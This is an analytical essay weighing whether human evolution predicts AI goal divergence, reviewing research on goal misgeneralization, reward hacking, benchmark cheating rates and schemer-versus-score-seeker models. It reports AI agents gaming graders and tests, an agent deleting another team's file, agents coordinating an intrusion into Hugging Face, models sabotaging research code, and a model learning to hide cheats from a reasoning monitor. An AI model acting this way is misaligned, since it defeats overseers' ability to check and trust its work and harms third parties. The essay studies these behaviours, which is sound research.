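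Barnett and colleagues are right that the list doesn't favour alien drives, but it hardly favours their own theory of human drives either. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and kill, so it is difficult to think of misbehaviour that human drives would rule out. Flattery is the extreme case, because four theories explain it equally well and so it can't help anyone choose between them. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as a sign of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues count it as a sign of human ones. Heylighen expects it because people select AI that pleases them, and Hendrycks notes that a product can spread by merely appearing useful.

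One kind of evidence might separate the two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that current models behave in very unhuman ways when they receive exotic inputs designed to confuse them. For example, a page of gibberish can lead a model to give instructions for a crime, which it wouldn't lead a person to do. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this evidence because they see no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to operate in an environment of such inputs. They may be right about that, but the model's responses could still reveal something about what is inside it.

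Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it weak evidence of good goals, since developers trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Doomimir, a character in Davis's dialogue, likewise says that of course the training seems to be working, because it optimised the system to seem good. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could raise the same suspicion about anybody. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

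A single bad conversation can be stronger evidence about a model's goals than a single good one. Suppose a model with the intended goals behaves well in 99% of conversations, and a model with other goals that has learned to look friendly behaves well in 95%. One good conversation then favours the intended goals by only 1.04 to 1, while one bad conversation favours the other goals by 5 to 1. But good conversations are far more common, and a hundred in a row would favour the intended goals by about 62 to 1 if they were independent. They aren't independent, because the same model produces them all, and a model that was waiting for an opportunity would behave well in every one. Even so, the good conversations should be counted along with the bad ones.

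One of several replies to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some dangers follow logically from how training works and may not appear until systems are very capable, so it is silly to object that nobody has seen them yet. This would be a good defence of a proof, but the evolution argument's third premise, that AI training resembles selection in the relevant respects, is a claim about the world and needs evidence.

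Another reader said that Barnett and colleagues had attacked a weak version of the case. This reader argued that AI goals don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish motives would be frightening enough. A third reader answered that Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on alien preferences, so a case without them is a different case. That seems correct. Defenders can shield an argument from any criticism by switching to a similar one when challenged and returning to the original later.

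One reader had the impression that people praise Yudkowsky's institute for foreseeing how modern systems exploit their scoring, and objected that researchers had seen this years before the institute existed. In a 1998 experiment, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Modern examples of the same fault are therefore poor evidence of unusual foresight, though this doesn't make the theory wrong.

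### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for predictions by saying that the details of what a trained mind will want are unpredictable. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson summarizes their book and lists ice cream, sucralose, sex with contraception and the peacock's tail as their examples of outcomes that were very hard to foresee.

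The peacock's tail does not belong with these examples, because it serves fitness. Peahens prefer males with large tails, so those males tend to have more offspring. The tail shows that selection can have surprising results, but not that the results diverge from what selection favoured.

Simplicia thinks the human outcome was not so hard to foresee. Aliens who studied early humans could have worked out that humans with advanced technology would care about sex, sugar and fun, not gene frequencies. Doomimir concedes that sane aliens would have predicted this. He adds that the same aliens could tell us what language models will care about instead of being helpful and honest, and that it would be three things humans have no words for. He seems to concede more than he notices, because if a competent observer could have predicted the outcome, then the unpredictability comes from the limits of our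 knowledge about training, and research could reduce it.

A blogger has informally tested the ice cream example. According to the book, aliens who knew about our need for fat, sugar and salt would have expected us to love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good* describes how the blogger served this dish at a writers' residency. About ten people tried it and six filled in a survey. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one scored them equally. Both foods averaged 8.5 out of 10.

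The taste test doesn't settle much, because its six volunteers compared a bear-fat dish that was new to them with their memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky replied that the dish isn't a popular supermarket product, and suspected that some of his admirers were set on proving him wrong. Others pointed out that nobody can farm bears. This seems to be the most important point, because the aliens would have predicted reasonably well what people enjoy but badly what people manufacture, which depends on cattle and sugar cane as much as on taste. The blogger still thinks Yudkowsky has a point, because what matters about a powerful AI is what it does in practice, and that will depend on such circumstances too.

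One reader argued that even the manufacturing was foreseeable. Docile grazing animals are easier to keep than bears, and plants yield more sugar than bees do. Cream is fat already mixed with water, so people can digest a bowlful, while a bowlful of pure fat would make them ill. Another reader found this plausible but noted that hindsight makes such reasoning much easier, and asked for a similar prediction about some odd feature of the evolved world that the first reader didn't already know about. The first reader objected that it is unclear what knowledge to exclude, since aliens who had watched people turn wolves into dogs would know about domestication. Both points are fair. An explanation of ice cream from someone who has eaten it is no better tested than a just-so story, and nobody can score the aliens' forecast without specifying what they knew, which nobody has done.

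Contraception was probably easier to foresee than ice cream. Early humans wanted sex, found infants a burden, and could work out causes and effects. An observer who knew this might well have guessed that people would try to separate sex from pregnancy. But the observer could still have failed to predict the fall in births, the divergence that writers on AI care about most, because family size depended partly on norms that people learned from their neighbours.

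### Why "the result will be strange" is hard to refute

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The claim about prediction is almost impossible to refute, because any outcome looks strange if we describe it in enough detail and familiar if we describe it loosely. For example, "people will like rich, sweet food" would have been a good forecast and "people will freeze sweetened cow's milk and eat it from a cone" an absurd one, though both describe the same taste.

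A very powerful AI that wanted what its developers intended would refute the part of the argument about alignment. But the authors say we could observe this only once the AI was too strong to correct, and they discount friendly behaviour before then. The claim could therefore be tested only by building an AI that, if they are right, would leave nobody alive to collect the evidence.

Unpredictability alone can't support the claim about alignment either, because someone who had no idea what an AI would want wouldn't know whether it would want something good. The book's prediction of near-certain disaster also depends on its view that acceptable goals are very rare. Doomimir quantifies this by supposing that a survivable future requires 100 bits of information about the AI's goals. Each bit halves the possibilities, so picking one motive out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. A developer would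 have to do the equivalent ten times without a mistake. Foreseeing that humans would like sex, sugar and fun provides far fewer than 100 bits.

The argument then depends on the 100, which he assumes without argument. Simplicia thinks the target may allow more error. She says that if somebody reconstructed most of a lost Shakespeare play correctly, the mistakes might not matter much. Human evolution can't settle their disagreement, because selection was never directed at a target that people would find acceptable.

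### What a fair test would need

A fair test has to fix the mapping from evolution to training before anyone sees the result. For a model that learns to write software, someone could declare in advance that reinforcement learning corresponds to selection, that the objective is working programs, and that the likely proxy is passing whichever tests the model has access to. The predicted divergence would be code that passes those tests but fails in use. The evolution argument doesn't imply a rate for such failures, so its defender has to supply one. The defender might predict 40% of tasks, and a sceptic 5%.

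If the model does 20 independent tasks and diverges in two of them, that result is about 61 times as probable on the sceptic's forecast as on the defender's. But if the defender had predicted only that the model would diverge at least once, the same result would confirm the prediction. That prediction had a probability of almost 100% on the defender's theory and 64% on the sceptic's, so its success would favour the defender by a ratio of 1.6. The same 20 tasks would therefore count slightly for the defender's theory or heavily against it, depending on how precisely the defender stated the forecast.

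The defender must also name a result that would count against the theory and that people could observe while they can still correct their AI systems. Someone can reasonably hold that today's models are too weak to be informative about the theory, but they should then not cite those models' misbehaviour as evidence for it.

Lastly, the analogy should help predict things other than doom. In one online debate, a critic asked what else it had ever predicted, and a defender listed examples. Models that fit their training data too closely do badly on other data, just as species that fit one habitat closely do badly in others. Training a model to resist attacks usually makes it worse at its ordinary work, and normal bacteria outcompete antibiotic-resistant ones when no antibiotics are present. The critic answered that such parallels are easy to find once both facts are known, and that the brain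 has a better record as an analogy because it gave engineers ideas for network designs that worked. This slightly understates evolution's record, because engineers also took from it the method of improving a network by random variation and selection.

The argument could still gain some support from experiments on models that pose no danger to anyone. If sparse feedback partly explains why human motives ended up so far from fitness, then a model that receives one score at the end of a long task should diverge more from its training objective than an otherwise identical model that receives a score at every step. If a change of environment is what exposes a proxy, then a few training examples in which the proxy and the objective conflict should reduce the divergence more than a great many in which they agree. If neither difference appeared, there would be strong reason to doubt the third premise.

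## Do trained systems behave as the evolution argument predicts?

Researchers have already run an experiment close to the second of these. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this version and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents could still cross the levels, but they tended to run past the coin to the far end.

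This is the first half of the human pattern, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy after its environment changes. In the second half, people who learn what selection favoured mostly remain indifferent to it. The evidence from AI systems is more complicated on this point, because some models seem to care a great deal about their score.

### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of the training levels. The larger the share, the less often the agents later ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result, and also that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level could then find it anywhere in a level. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) still learned the wrong goal after training on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end. Training examples that separated the proxy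 from the objective therefore helped more than a very large number in which the two agreed.

It is less clear how indifferent these agents were to the coin. The agent in *CoinRun* got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that crosses a level from left to right will run into many coins by accident, and the small advantage over the baseline could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found slightly more interest in the coin, since their agents missed it less often than an agent that completely ignored it would have.

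*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved its results, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin. Human ancestors had no concept of fitness either, so the analogy seems to hold for the cause as well as the result. But this also means CoinRun can't show what an agent would do if it understood its objective.

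### Cheating in language models

Language models can understand their objective, and most of the recent evidence about them concerns reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. Brennan and colleagues note that it then also behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks. In one task, it tried to sabotage research code about 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

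The human case does little to explain this. Sabotage had not gone along with reward in training, so it isn't a proxy like sweet food. A few words permitting the model to cheat also changed what it learned from the same rewards. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* suggests another explanation. A language model learns from human text to simulate many characters, and Anthropic proposes that the traits of one of them, the Assistant, largely determine how the finished system behaves. If so, rewarding a model for cheating may make its character more like a cheat, and cheats in human writing tend to do other bad things. A model that has permission to cheat isn't being dishonest when it does, so its character need not change. This explanation has no parallel in human evolution, because natural selection had no existing human characters to select from.

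Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often models cheat when nobody has taught them to. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results for 20 models include 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate of the 20.

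Gray Swan counts quite different behaviors as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. That agent followed a proxy, free space, instead of what its user wanted. Tampering with the scorer is a different behavior, so we can't tell from a single cheating rate which pattern a model fits.

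*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI tested five models, with 475 runs each. When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI concluded that the details of training matter a good deal. Gray Swan's results agree with this, since two models from the same company differ by 55 percentage points.

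### Agents that studied their grader

The most striking case of AI agents caring about their score came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine over a thousand of the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that many of the agents had tasks that a set-up mistake had made impossible. Much of the agents' joint effort went into getting the automated grader to pass them anyway. Even the intrusion seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked.

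People who understand inclusive fitness rarely act on that knowledge, but these agents developed a detailed, partly wrong theory of what would earn a pass and spent days trying to act on it. In the cases the investigators saw where agents discussed altering the records of their own actions, they wanted to fool the grader, not the people running the test. They also realised that the intrusion was unethical and outside their task. So the agents seem to have understood both what their developers wanted and what the grader would reward, and many pursued the latter.

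But wanting a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. Recruiter agents sometimes pressed them to volunteer. In at least one case, the recruiter argued that the volunteer had already lost its chance of passing and so would lose little by volunteering. Other agents refused to take part or held back. Brennan and colleagues caution that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not meant for release. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can become preoccupied with a grader, but we can't reliably infer from it how often this happens.

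Cheating also has less purposeful explanations. *Why do models task game* finds that models that cheat more as agents also tend to make up plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. Making up an answer may just be a habit of producing something that looks finished, and some cheating could come from the same habit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. That seems too pessimistic for practical purposes, because assuming different goals leads to different predictions about what a model will do next. The argument is still a good reason not to infer a motive from a single kind of behaviour.

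### One score, several motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, December 2025) explains why the same training could produce such different motives. It uses the term "cognitive patterns" for computations inside a model that influence what the model does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions. A pattern therefore tends to survive if it causes behaviour that leads training to keep it, whatever the pattern is aimed at. To predict a trained system's motives, one can ask how well each possible motive would have preserved itself during training.

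Three kinds of trained system earn equally high reward. A score-seeker, which belongs to the wider category of "fitness-seekers", has reward itself, or something very close to it, as its goal. A schemer has some other long-term goal, and earns reward so that developers will keep it in use. The third kind, a "kludge", has a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together happen to earn the highest reward.

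Suppose that one programming task in 20 has a faulty test, which a program can pass only if it contains the wrong answer that the test expects. All three kinds of model can earn full reward by writing that answer into the program. A model whose only goal is to do what its developers intended earns at most 95% of the full reward. The table adds two situations that this training doesn't include.

| Motive | Sound test | Faulty test | Developers openly offer a high score for doing harm | A safe chance to gain lasting power |
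|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers intended | Solves the task | Reports the fault | Refuses | Declines |
| Score-seeker | Solves the task | Writes in the answer | Accepts | Takes it if it raises the current score |
| Kludge | Solves the task | Writes in the answer | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |
| Schemer | Solves the task | Writes in the answer | Refuses, to stay in use | Takes it |

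Present-day humans are most like the kludge. In Carlsmith's thought experiment, much more selection might lead to a population dominated by people who value fitness itself, like the score-seeker, or who want descendants for the sake of a cause, like the schemer. Score-seekers differ from present-day humans in that they value the very thing they were selected for, but both cases are compatible with the same theory of selection.

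Mallen and Shlegeris suggest why AI training might move away from a kludge of narrow motives when human evolution did not. A model sometimes meets a new kind of task for which it has no suitable motive yet, although it can already work out what would score well. Each time, training strengthens the more general motives at the expense of the narrow ones. Our ancestors could not work out what selection favoured, so they were never under this pressure. Developers may use only a few kinds of scoring, though, and then one narrow motive for each would be enough.

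The intended motives can also survive training, even though they earn slightly less reward in the example. Mallen and Shlegeris think pretraining still has a large influence on current models, and that many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so training can't reinforce those cheats. Training may also change a model's beliefs instead of its motives. A model that loses reward because of a faulty test could come to believe that its developers want it to hard-code the expected answer. It would stop once they convinced it otherwise, while a score-seeker would keep cheating wherever that still earned reward.

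### What happens when developers select against cheating?

Mallen and Shlegeris call the offer in the fourth column of the table an honest test. Developers could use such tests to reject score-seekers, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay on the model, warns that this may favour motives that are harder to notice. An AI that wants above all to remain in use would turn the offer down, and so would a schemer.

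Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 have the intended motives, 30 are score-seekers and 10 are schemers. A test rejects 90% of the score-seekers, 10% of the schemers and none of the good models, which leaves 60 good models, 3 score-seekers and 9 schemers. The test is well worth running because it raises the chance of releasing a good model from 60% to 83%, but it also raises the chance of releasing a schemer from 10% to 12.5%.

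Google has measured a milder effect of this kind. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any production model, where the scoring also acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If cheats rose in proportion to the signs of cheating, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (0.364 × 1.26 ÷ 0.112), while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

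The model had learned to satisfy the penalty by saying less, which left less for the scoring to detect. Training could have produced this without any intention to hide on the model's part, just as evolution gave tigers a colour that deer can't distinguish from green.

### Sorting the results

Some of the evidence for intended behaviour comes from Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training, but that it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes how Google designs such tests. The model gets an ordinary coding task in a real research codebase, where it could also tamper with a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads its reasoning. The task gives it no reason to touch the safeguard. The main weakness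 of this method is that models are increasingly able to recognise tests.

| Result | Closest pattern | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agents run past the coin | Human: a proxy replaces the objective | The agents may not represent the coin at all |
| An agent deletes another team's file to free up space | Human | A single example |
| OpenAI's agents study their grader and try to fool it | The reverse: pursuit of the score | Some agents risked their own scores |
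| A model trained to cheat also sabotages research code | Neither | Researchers supplied the cheats |
| Gemini 4 Argon leaves monitoring alone | Intended | It may have recognised the tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra does not cheat in 99.2% of runs | Intended | A schemer could also behave well |

Other cases also fit neither the human pattern nor its reverse. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers. A model that coaches a whistleblower has no obvious score to gain. It may be applying a moral idea it learned from human text where its developers did not want it.

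Someone who knew only the human case would have correctly predicted the CoinRun result. They probably would not have expected agents to spend days on a grader, and they could not have predicted that one model would cheat nearly 80 times as often as another in the same scenarios.

### How much weight does the analogy keep?

The human case is no longer needed to show that gradient descent can produce a system that competently pursues something other than its training objective. The CoinRun result shows this directly, without relying on the third premise.

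The human case adds even less to an estimate of how often this happens. After a generous allowance for doubts about its relevance, it moved an undecided person's expected chance of matching goals from 50% to about 45%. Cheating rates, by comparison, differed by 55 points between two Google models. Cheating rates don't measure goals, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between the models suggests that anyone forecasting a system's behaviour should first ask how its developers trained it.

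Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that present systems may not represent far more capable ones. A schemer would behave well until it had a real chance to gain power, so good results from current tests might not carry over. Carlsmith put the chance at about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained by the standard methods of 2023, would be performing well in substantial part to gain power later, and he expected the risk to rise with more powerful models. Anthropic likewise doubts that its account of models in terms of characters will remain accurate as reinforcement learning after pretraining becomes longer and more intensive. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased, but this is only slightly reassuring, because a schemer might cheat less as it became better at avoiding suspicion.

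The same reply weakens the argument from human evolution. Humans differ from future, far more capable AI systems in ways that current models do not, such as having no training on human text and no parameters that gradient descent adjusts. If current models are too different from those systems to be evidence about them, it is hard to see why humans would be more similar.

Reflection and culture may be an exception. In a follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen writes that the model leaves out their effects, which could turn out to be the main causes of AI motives. Much of what people want comes from other people, as the spread of small families across Europe shows, and no AI system has yet had centuries to accumulate a culture. Humans therefore remain the best-studied example of how motives change when agents deliberate and learn from one another over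 long periods. The OpenAI incident is a much shorter example among AI agents. At its height, 533 agents were active on the shared message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the intrusion. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents thought this would help the group cheat, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers".
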